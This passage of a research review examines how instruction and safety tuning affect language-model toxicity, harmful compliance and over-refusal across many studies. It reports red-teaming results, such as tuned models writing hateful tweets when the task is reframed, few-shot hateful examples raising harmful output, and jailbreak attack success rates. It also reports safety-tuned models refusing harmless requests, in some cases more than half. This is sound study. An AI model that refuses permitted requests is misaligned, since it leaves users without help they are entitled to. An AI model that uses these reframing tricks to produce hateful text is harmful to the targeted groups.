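Both studies that tested the base and tuned versions of Llama side by side found that tuning made it less toxic. Figures from different studies are not directly comparable, because the prompts and classifiers differ and a toxicity probability is not the same measure as a share of outputs. For example, comparing the base model's 7.8% from Hawkins and colleagues with the tuned model's 39.5% from the ToxiGen test would wrongly suggest that tuning made Llama five times as toxic.

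Even similar prompts can produce very different toxicity rates. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports a rate of 58.8% for an unmodified Gemma 2-2B on 1,199 "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, scored with Perspective. Hawkins and colleagues used severe prompts from the same dataset and found a rate of 10.4% for the base version of that model and 1.1% for the tuned one. The rate can also change with the test sample within a single paper. Zhang, Jiang and Zou report 33.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in one experiment and 26.8% in another.

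ToxiGen results vary the most, because researchers have turned it into several different tests. In the version Ettinger and colleagues ran, Olmo 3 Instruct scored 100, the best possible score, after supervised training, after DPO and at the end of training. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored 100, although Zhang, Jiang and Zou found 37.1% of its outputs toxic. We can't use this test to separate the effects of Olmo's training stages because every saved version got a perfect score, though those versions should otherwise be ideal for that comparison.

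Drops in toxicity are safer to compare across studies than toxicity levels, but the size of the drop also depends on the test. On toxic or severe prompts, tuning cut Llama 3.1's toxicity rate by about half in one study and about a third in the other.

### InstructGPT, stage by stage

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3, the supervised-only model and the final InstructGPT model on the same prompts, so their results come closer to isolating the effect of supervised tuning. They drew 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, spread evenly over the range of prompt toxicity. This sample has a larger share of toxic prompts than the full dataset, and they note that this inflates the absolute toxicity scores.

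Every model completed each prompt under three conditions: with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use the most biased and offensive language possible. The models ran at temperature 0, and their continuations ended at the first line break. These are the mean Perspective scores for the 175-billion-weight models:

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised only | InstructGPT |
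|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. Its toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's when both were told to be respectful, and 40% higher when both were told to be offensive.

InstructGPT's training made it better at following instructions, whether to be respectful or offensive. The gap in scores between the respectful and offensive conditions measures how much an instruction changes the model's output. It was 0.052 for GPT-3, 0.057 for the supervised model and 0.204 for InstructGPT. Supervised training hardly changed the gap, so nearly all of the increase came with the later training. A version trained without pretraining text mixed into the reinforcement learning still scored 0.427 when told to be offensive, so the mixing was not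 the cause.

The effect of tuning also depended on model size. In the offensive condition, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 0.263, barely above the 0.250 of GPT-3 at the same size. The 6-billion-parameter version scored 0.512, the highest of any model in the test.

OpenAI's contractors also rated continuations of 1,729 of the prompts, with and without the instruction to be respectful. Like Perspective, they rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the instruction and about as toxic without it. They rated the supervised-only model the least toxic of the three. But they also found that its continuations followed least well from the prompts, and they liked them least, even though raters had preferred this model to GPT-3 on customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate text. Very short text has little room for offensive content,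 so some of the model's apparent advantage may not be a useful improvement.

The difference between the last two columns of the table also includes the effect of a change in supervised training. Reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model than the one in the table. That model had gone through the data twice instead of 16 times, with some pretraining text mixed in.

Developers now train models to refuse offensive instructions, but the training does not always work. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) had tuned models reply to hateful statements as the second speaker in a dialogue and, in a separate test, rewrite the statements as engaging tweets with the same meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave hateful replies to 0.35% of the English statements but wrote hateful tweets for 33.2% of them. The rates for GPT-4o mini, which also judged all the outputs,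 were 0% for replies and 1.5% for tweets.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling tuned models to avoid toxicity makes their output less toxic. The models received a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and then 1,200 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Tuned models had an average toxicity of 17.7% with a neutral system prompt and 13.5% with one that prohibited toxic content. For models with further supervised training on step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 41.9% and 40.9%, so the prohibition had almost no effect on them.

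### Other languages

Nearly all of these tests are in English, as is most published safety data. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) has the widest comparison across languages. They collected 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, mostly from web pages. The prompts average about 400 tokens, far longer than those in RealToxicityPrompts. They tested 62 models on a sample of 5,000 prompts per language, generated ten continuations of up to 512 tokens per prompt, and scored them with Perspective.

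Base models had the highest average toxicity, at 0.281. Models with only instruction tuning averaged 0.40 standard deviations lower, and models with preference training averaged 0.43 lower. The difference between the two tuned groups was negligible, which suggests that instruction tuning alone produces most of the reduction. However, the groups contain different models and may differ in other ways, such as the quality of their base models.

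Jain and colleagues also measured the correlation between a prompt's toxicity and that of its continuation. It was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for instruction-tuned models and 0.49 for preference-trained ones. Tuned models are less likely to match the tone of an abusive text, possibly because they answer it or decline to continue it.

The researchers compared languages using six multilingual models, all of them tuned. Toxicity was lowest in Russian and Dutch and high in Hindi and Czech. It tended to be higher in languages with less training text, but the differences were modest. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 0.197 in the languages with the most training text, 0.207 in the middle group and 0.216 in those with the least. The smallest model, bloomz-560m, had the lowest toxicity overall, which the researchers attributed to its short, poor continuations. These averaged 96 characters, compared with 524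 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. InstructGPT's supervised-only model may have scored well for a similar reason.

The study covers 17 languages, all supported by Perspective, so it leaves out the languages with the least data. Perspective's accuracy also varies by language. For nine languages, the researchers found so little toxic text that they machine-translated about 70,000 prompts.

Hu and colleagues found larger differences in their study, which covered five languages of Singapore. These are the percentages of hateful outputs from three of the six tuned models they tested:

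| Model and task | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replies | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.59 | 1.90 | 3.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tweets | 33.2 | 54.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tweets | 0.1 | 36.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, tweets | 1.5 | 32.2 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.0 |

On the tweet task, all three models did much worse in Singlish, an English-based creole, than in standard English. The amount of training text cannot fully explain the differences between languages, since Llama wrote more hateful tweets in Chinese, a well-resourced language, than in Tamil.

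Tuning models for Southeast Asian languages did not reliably reduce hateful replies. SeaLLM, one such model, gave hateful replies to 14.6% of the Tamil statements, the highest rate of the six models. SEA-LION, another, did so for only 0.9% of the Chinese statements and 0.1% of the Tamil ones. When the prompt included two examples of hateful dialogue, those rates rose to 61.5% and 58.4%, compared with 8.8% in English.

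*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety training in English transfers unreliably to other languages. The two studies above are consistent with that, but neither tested the corresponding base models in each language. A tuned model may be more toxic in Tamil because tuning had less effect in that language, or because the base model was already more toxic in it. Running the base versions on the same prompts would help separate these explanations.

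### What the comparisons leave open

Side-by-side tests show that developers' training after pretraining usually makes models less toxic, at least in English, but not which part of the training was responsible. Meta, Google and Mistral have not published the data they used to tune these models, so outsiders cannot tell how many safety examples it contained or whether any of it concerned toxic language. A developer could also have filtered abusive text out of ordinary examples, which might also reduce toxicity.

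Llama-2-7B-chat and the tuned Gemma models have all had preference training, so their results cannot be credited to supervised tuning alone. Mistral-Instruct may be the closest to a supervised-only case, as Jain and colleagues class it as instruction-tuned without preference training. If that is true of the version that Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu tested, supervised training alone can cut toxicity after harmless prompts from 21.7% to 4.7%. Its smaller effect after toxic prompts, a drop from 99.5% to 79.3%, might reflect the lack of preference training, but Mistral and Llama differ in too many other ways to be sure.

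The InstructGPT results are the best evidence on the effects of each training stage. They suggest that supervised training slightly lowered toxicity, from 0.231 to 0.211, when the prompt contained no instruction. But they cover one model family from 2022, and the demonstrations used in training prioritized helpfulness.

Researchers also cannot tell from a lower score whether the tuned model continued the sentence politely or declined to continue it. To find the cause of a change, they have to tune a base model themselves, on data they can inspect and edit.

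## Experiments that change the training examples

If researchers train copies of one base model in the same way on different examples, any difference between the resulting models beyond chance must come from the examples. Such experiments help researchers work out why tuning makes a model less toxic. The model might improve because it learned to answer requests, trained on good prose, or saw safe responses to sensitive requests.

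### Eighty answers written to express values

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) at OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on only 80 questions and answers. They first chose eight sensitive topics, including health, terrorism and injustice, and wrote a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.

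Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology ("Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?"). The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", focused on topics on which the model had done badly. A professional writer produced answers of 40 to 340 words, and the researchers checked them against the positions.

They also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. The passages had a similar spread of lengths and took no particular stance. They did this with GPT-3 at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights.

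The test had 40 new questions, five per topic, and each model answered each question three times. Perspective scored the answers for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults, and the researchers averaged the four scores. Three people also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each answer matched the stated positions, without knowing which model had written it.

The models tuned on the 80 answers had lower average toxicity than the base models at every size, and the control models fell in between. Larger base models were more toxic, so tuning made the most difference at 175 billion weights. Human ratings also improved most in the largest models, though the gain varied by topic. At the largest size, the average rating rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism.

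Most of this was not memorisation, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training data. Solaiman and Dennison suspect the training examples drew out behaviour the model had already learned in pretraining.

The human ratings also covered harm in replies that are not rude, which a toxicity classifier would probably miss. In one test question, a child describes sexual abuse by a teacher. The base model replied that it was not for the child to question the teacher. The tuned model identified the abuse and suggested telling the police or another adult, but it also said the child should be grateful to have a choice.

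Tuning reduced the largest model's ability only slightly. In the published scores, 11 of 18 test results changed by less than one percentage point (the paper's summary counts 12). The largest change was a drop of 2.1 points in six-digit addition.

One weakness of the control is that its passages were ordinary prose, while the 80 examples and all the test prompts used a question-and-answer format. The tuned models may have outperformed the control models partly because they were trained on that format. A control set of questions and equally well-written answers that avoided the sensitive topics would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples' content.

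### Whose values the answers expressed

Solaiman and Dennison wrote the positions themselves, drawing on US law and international human rights law. They describe this as the perspective they felt able to model and do not present it as universal. Few people would object to opposing violence, but other positions are easier to dispute, such as opposing non-conventional medicine, including traditional herbal medicine, as a scientific alternative to medical treatment. The model was supposed to be politically nonpartisan unless human rights or the law were at stake.

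The raters received a guide to the positions and scored how closely each answer followed it. Their high ratings show that 80 examples can move a model towards a chosen set of values, but not whether those values are good. The group was also 74% white, and nobody in it was over 54.

Solaiman and Dennison think the method could in theory support nearly any position, because GPT-3 was trained on so much text. They suggest tuning a model on the opposite values as a further control. They also warn that the method may work less well for cultures that appear rarely in the pretraining data.

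### One base model and twelve datasets

PALMS used data written for the purpose, while Wang and colleagues compared twelve public datasets by training the same LLaMA base models on each one. They measured toxicity with a version of ToxiGen that prompts the model to produce hateful language about various groups. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs.

| Training data | Source of the responses | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
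|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Self-instruct | GPT-3 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Dolly | People | 72.1 | 78.9 |
| SuperNI | Academic datasets | 85.3 | 77.3 |
| Flan V2 | Academic datasets | 77.5 | 61.4 |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 35.8 | 55.7 |
| CoT | Academic datasets with written reasoning | 63.0 | 43.9 |
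| Baize | ChatGPT | 77.2 | 41.2 |
| Open Assistant | People | 39.2 | 5.2 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

All twelve datasets teach a model to follow instructions, yet the 13B results range from 1.2% to 92.0%. Instruction format alone therefore does not make a model less toxic. Code-Alpaca and Self-instruct even made the 13B model more toxic. The test invites toxic text, so this may simply reflect better instruction-following, as it did for InstructGPT. (The same datasets also had very different effects on ability, and none was best on every test.)

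The most informative comparison is between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which have the same number of examples and essentially the same instructions. Davinci-003 wrote the responses in Alpaca, and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca. Switching to GPT-4's responses cut the toxic share from 58.1% to 1.2% in the 13B model and from 63.2% to 3.9% in the 7B model. GPT-4's responses are also about two and a half times as long, so the datasets differ in more than safety.

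Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The paper gives one figure for each dataset and model size, and several datasets rank differently at 7B and 13B. Dolly, for example, lowered toxicity by 13 points in the smaller model and by 4 in the larger.

### Did the models learn to refuse?

Some of the tuned models were less toxic than the chatbots that wrote their training data. On the same test, ChatGPT produced toxic text 27.7% of the time and GPT-4 10.6%, compared with 0.1% for the 13B version of Tülu, which Wang and colleagues trained on a mixture of seven datasets including ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca. They hypothesise that their models overfitted to refusals and so declined to write anything even moderately toxic, while the GPT models balanced refusing with being helpful.

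The refusals presumably came from the chatbots' own responses, but Wang and colleagues did not test this, and their results suggest that the source of the data is not the only factor. ChatGPT wrote Baize, yet the 13B model trained on it was toxic 41.2% of the time. Baize may contain few requests that ChatGPT would refuse, which would leave the model few examples of caution to learn from.

The results for Open Assistant support the same conclusion. People wrote this dataset, and training on it still cut the 13B model's toxicity to 5.2%. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that Guanaco, a model trained on part of Open Assistant, refused many harmful instructions. They concluded that the dataset must include some safety examples. Guanaco gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 of 50 for a LLaMA model trained on Alpaca. Guanaco's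 prompt also described a polite assistant, which may have helped.

The effect of Open Assistant nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues combined it with three other datasets that people had written or adapted. Open Assistant made up about 14% of the examples in that mixture, and the resulting 13B model was toxic 76.9% of the time. The other examples seem to have diluted whatever safe behaviour the model learned from Open Assistant.

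Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by removing every refusal from GPT4-Alpaca and training the model again. If toxicity rose towards the 58.1% seen with Alpaca, the refusals would be responsible for the lower toxicity. Researchers could also add refusals to a dataset that has few and see whether toxicity falls. In both experiments, they would need to read the outputs to check whether the model had refused.

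### Adding safety examples in steps

Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The harmful requests came from Anthropic's published attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to reword the requests as instructions and write safe responses, mostly refusals, then reviewed the responses by hand. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA and found similar patterns in all three.

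They measured harm with a classifier trained on people's ratings of harmful conversations, on a scale from 0 to 4, and with OpenAI's moderation service. Harm began to fall on both measures with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. With 500, LLaMA 7B had an average harm score of 1.22 on malicious instructions.

Neither measure is fully independent of the training data. The classifier learned from the same Anthropic collection that supplied the requests, and the moderation service comes from the company whose model wrote the responses. But two of the researchers also compared responses without knowing which model had produced them, and judged the safety-tuned models safer.

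The safety examples had no clear effect on the quality of other responses. The table gives accuracy for LLaMA 7B on three tests of comprehension and everyday knowledge. The last column is the percentage of times ChatGPT preferred the model's response to one from Davinci-003.

| Safety examples added | Share of training data | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | Preferred to Davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
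| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 33.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

Each preference figure is based on 300 prompts and has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the differences in that column could easily be due to chance. The first three tests would not detect over-refusal because they contain no requests that look dangerous.

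To measure over-refusal, the researchers used 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo. The models responded to more of these prompts as if they were unsafe as the number of safety examples grew. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B did so for more than half of the prompts. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In that case, a model can fit the data well by refusing whenever a prompt contains a word like "kill" or "shoot".

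Zhou, Liu and colleagues used far fewer safety examples in 2023 when they tuned LIMA, a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights. Only 13 of its 1,000 carefully chosen training examples concerned safety. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the malice was implicit. We can't tell how much the 13 examples contributed to these results without a version trained only on the other 987.

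### More safety data on newer base models

Models from 2023 had much less pretraining than current ones, so the useful number of safety examples may have changed. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They tuned the base model on all of Alpaca and then trained it on safety examples alone, whereas Bianchi and colleagues mixed the two.

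The share of unsafe responses was 2.75% after 600 safety examples, 1.00% after 1,000 and 0.70% after 1,800. Most of the benefit again came from the first thousand or so examples. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. However, the prompts used to measure unsafe responses came from the same collection as the training examples, which probably made the test easy.

On public tests, the same approach caused much more over-refusal. After Li and colleagues trained the model on 2,400 safety examples, it refused an average of 56% of the harmless requests in five test sets. Bianchi and colleagues' result with 2,000 examples therefore seems to hold for a newer model, although the tests were different.

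Li and colleagues also compared full safety datasets with random samples of 2,400 examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B after Alpaca training and the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. The table gives average percentages over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless ones. LIS is the researchers' own dataset, and half of it is harmless requests that look harmful.

| Safety data | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal |
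|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
| WildJailbreak, 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| LIS, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |

Training on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples, over a hundred times as many as in the sample, made Qwen hardly any safer but cut Llama's rate of unsafe responses from 17.7% to 10.8%. Even so, 2,400 examples from either TRIDENT set made Llama safer than all of WildJailbreak did, though they also led to more over-refusal.

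LIS had the best balance by the researchers' combined measure, but it was not the safest dataset, and its lead depends on the test. On XSTest, Llama refused 34.8% of the safe prompts after training on LIS and only 6.4% after training on all of WildJailbreak. On FalseReject, it refused 10.5% after training on LIS and 48.7% after training on WildJailbreak. LIS may have had an advantage on FalseReject because the instructions for writing its harmless requests drew on that project.

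Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, tuned Qwen3 base models on about 10,000 examples and varied how many concerned safety. They also varied whether the responses came from the base model itself or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Base model | Source of the responses | No safety examples | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
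| Qwen3 1.7B | Itself | 26.3 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Claude | 37.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | Itself | 13.6 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | Claude | 29.1 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | Itself | 11.6 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Claude | 20.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |

Harm fell in five of the six cases when half of the training examples were safety examples. Increasing the share from half to all reduced harm further in four cases and raised it in two. These amounts are far above the 500 to 1,000 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues found sufficient, so small or mixed gains from the second increase fit the earlier pattern.

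General examples can weaken the effect of safety examples. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) describes an experiment that combined a fixed set of 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. More general data protected the model's other abilities but reduced the gain in safety. This may also explain the weak result from Wang and colleagues' mixture with Open Assistant. A figure such as "500 examples" therefore applies only to a particular mixture and training method.

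Adding safety data can also make models less safe if the data is poor. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into mathematics training for models that had already been tuned. The models became less safe as more examples came from the BeaverTails dataset. A few examples from another dataset, Aegis, helped considerably, but adding more sometimes made attacks succeed more often. The paper attributes the BeaverTails result to noisy examples and the Aegis result to narrow coverage.

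Coverage can matter even when the number of examples and their source stay the same. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core in several ways. One way used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They picked short prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible. Compared with a random choice, this cut unsafe responses from 19.7% to 10.0% on one set of disguised harmful requests, but only from 3.5% to 2.2% on plain harmful requests from the same benchmark.

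### Harmless requests that look harmful

If over-refusal comes from a lack of harmless lookalikes, adding some should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this on their tuned Llama model, keeping the total at 2,400 examples and using the same public tests as above:

| Training examples | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 harmful requests with safe responses | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| 1,200 of these and 1,200 harmless lookalikes | 4.4% | 27.7% |
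| 2,400 harmless lookalikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Replacing half of the harmful requests with harmless lookalikes halved over-refusal and raised unsafe responses by 2.3 points. Because this experiment added lookalikes and removed harmful requests at the same time, it cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A second experiment kept its 1,200 harmful requests and added 1,200 lookalikes. Over-refusal fell from 12.0% to 1.4% on the researchers' own prompts, and unsafe responses rose from 0.85% to 1.10%. Most of the over-refusal in that model therefore came from the lack of lookalikes in its training data.

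*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares Alpaca with harmless requests built around the same cues as the harmful training examples, using each as the harmless half of the training data. Models trained with Alpaca refused many harmless requests. Models trained with the matched requests refused far fewer and remained safe against harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues also used Alpaca as their general data, so this result supports their explanation for the over-refusal they saw.

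### Safe responses that fail to teach safety

A response can be safe in itself and still be a poor training example. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, studied this in models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models had already been tuned extensively, so the results may not apply fully to base models. Each training set contained 1,000 responses to harmful requests and 100 harmless examples from XSTest, and the researchers varied only the kind of response to the harmful requests.

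One set of responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, with its usual prompt. A second came from the same model, prompted to refuse harmful requests at once and not to look for ways to comply. A third used a fixed one-sentence refusal with no reasoning. The table gives the average success rate of three kinds of attack on 50 harmful questions.

| Model | Before safety training | DeepSeek-R1, usual prompt | DeepSeek-R1, improved prompt | Fixed refusal |
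|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 26.7% |

The improved prompt worked much better on all four models, even though a classifier had rated both sets of DeepSeek-R1 responses as safe. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the difference to reasoning in which DeepSeek-R1 rejected the harmful request but hesitated over its framing, such as a role the user had asked the model to play. In a smaller experiment with 250 examples, removing other kinds of risky reasoning did not help, but also removing the hesitant reasoning cut the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

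The fixed refusal made Qwen3-14B very safe but had no effect on the average for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. It also damaged some models' reasoning, so it was a poor choice even where it improved safety. The wording of a refusal also affects over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), models trained on the reasons for refusing, without the stock refusal sentence, refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

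### Format, prose or safe responses

The evidence is strongest for the effect of safe responses. Bianchi and colleagues kept the general examples fixed and added only safety examples, so the format and most of the prose in the training data stayed the same, and harm fell. The Alpaca pair from Wang and colleagues is consistent with this, but the quality of the prose also changed in that pair.

The format of the examples affects how far that safety extends. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models on safety examples that phrased harmful requests as questions ("How do I break into a house?") and others on the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Even the model without safety examples usually disagreed when asked whether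 it believed a hateful claim, but it still wrote an argument for the claim when told to. Safety examples need to cover the ways people make requests.

The evidence that good prose in the training examples reduces toxicity is weaker. In PALMS, high-quality neutral passages lowered toxicity somewhat, so prose may have an effect of its own. Solaiman and Dennison also recall that they first used answers written by one of the researchers, who was not a professional writer. The resulting model wrote worse and seemed more biased, but they did not measure this properly. However, training LLaMA 13B on Dolly's human-written responses left it almost as toxic as before.

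Training on safe responses to harmful requests cannot alone explain some of Zhao and colleagues' results. Before tuning, 34.1% of harmful requests to Qwen3 4B succeeded. This fell to 13.6% after the model was tuned on general examples with responses it had written itself, although none of the examples concerned safety. With Claude's responses, it fell only to 29.1%. Both sets of responses followed a template that includes reasoning about the user's intent and the consequences of an answer, and this reasoning might carry over to harmful requests. However, the template can't explain why the model's own responses lowered the success rate so much more than Claude's, and the experiment was not designed to find out.

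## What tuning changes inside the model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rarely gave hateful replies but often wrote hateful tweets when asked, so tuning had not removed its ability to write such text. Tuning might have erased part of that ability, or only made the model less likely to use it. To find out, researchers compare base and tuned models token by token, examine their internal activity, and vary the pretraining data.

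### A style the base model already had

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis when they introduced LIMA. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which format to use when interacting with people.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) directly compared the token choices of tuned and base models. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and recorded how it ranked the tuned model's chosen token. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

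Tokens outside the base model's top three count as "shifted". The paper puts their share at 5% to 7% in three pairs of models, slightly below the 7.8% that its figures for Llama-2 imply. It classes two of the tuned models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-Instruct, as supervised only, so the pattern does not depend on preference training. Most shifted tokens are part of an assistant's style, such as "However", "Here" and "Remember", or of refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Factual words seldom shifted. For example, in an answer about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first.

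These percentages make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is. At each position, the base model was given the tuned model's preceding text, so it never had to continue from its own choices. If it had a 77.7% chance of agreeing with the tuned model at each position, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 20-token passage on its own only about 0.6% of the time. The shifted tokens also include those that start a refusal, and one such token can determine the rest of the response. A change to 5% of tokens could therefore account for nearly all of a change in harmlessness.

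Lin and colleagues also showed that a base model can behave like an assistant without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three fixed examples, written in a careful assistant's style, before each request. With URIAL, strong base models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat on ratings that covered helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Retraining only the output layer

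Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, measured how much of the effect of tuning can be reproduced by changing only a model's last layer. This layer is a matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. They trained only this matrix in base Llama-2 to imitate the probabilities of Llama-2-chat. The modified model could choose different words, but its internal state for any given text was the same as before.

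| Model | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Harmful responses (AdvBench) | Maths (GSM) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.037 | 0.34 |
| 7B, new output layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.140 | 0.66 |
| 7B chat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.230 | 0.68 |
| 13B base | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.23 |
| 13B, new output layer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.226 | 0.55 |
| 13B chat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.324 | 0.71 |

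The new output layer removed all the toxicity this test could detect. The modified models still answered maths questions, so they had not learned to refuse everything. The base model's internal state must therefore already have differed between prompts that call for a refusal and prompts that do not.

In maths, the new layer recovered only 53% of the chat model's gain at 7B and 62% at 13B. On a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the modified model copied the chat model's step-by-step layout and got the cost of each item right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894 instead of $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that detoxification is largely superficial but alignment as a whole is not.

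Llama-2-chat also had preference training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of supervised tuning. Both models scored 0.00, but a harder test might reveal differences between them. The paper's other comparisons suggest that not every assistant style is safe. Tuning on LIMA's data raised the ToxiGen score to 0.86 at 7B and 0.91 at 13B, while the URIAL prompt, whose examples include safety disclaimers, lowered it to 0.00.

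Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes calling alignment superficial if access to the pretrained model greatly reduces the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. With that access, programs of a few kilobytes were enough for strong performance in maths, translation and instruction following. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training showed that pretraining made strong performance reachable, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and that later training cut this to less than a kilobyte. So tuning can make an ability much easier to bring out even if the model acquired it in pretraining. The paper did not apply its measure to toxicity.

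### Safety in the first few tokens

Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ most at the start of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, examined this for harmful requests. They measured the difference with *KL divergence*, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

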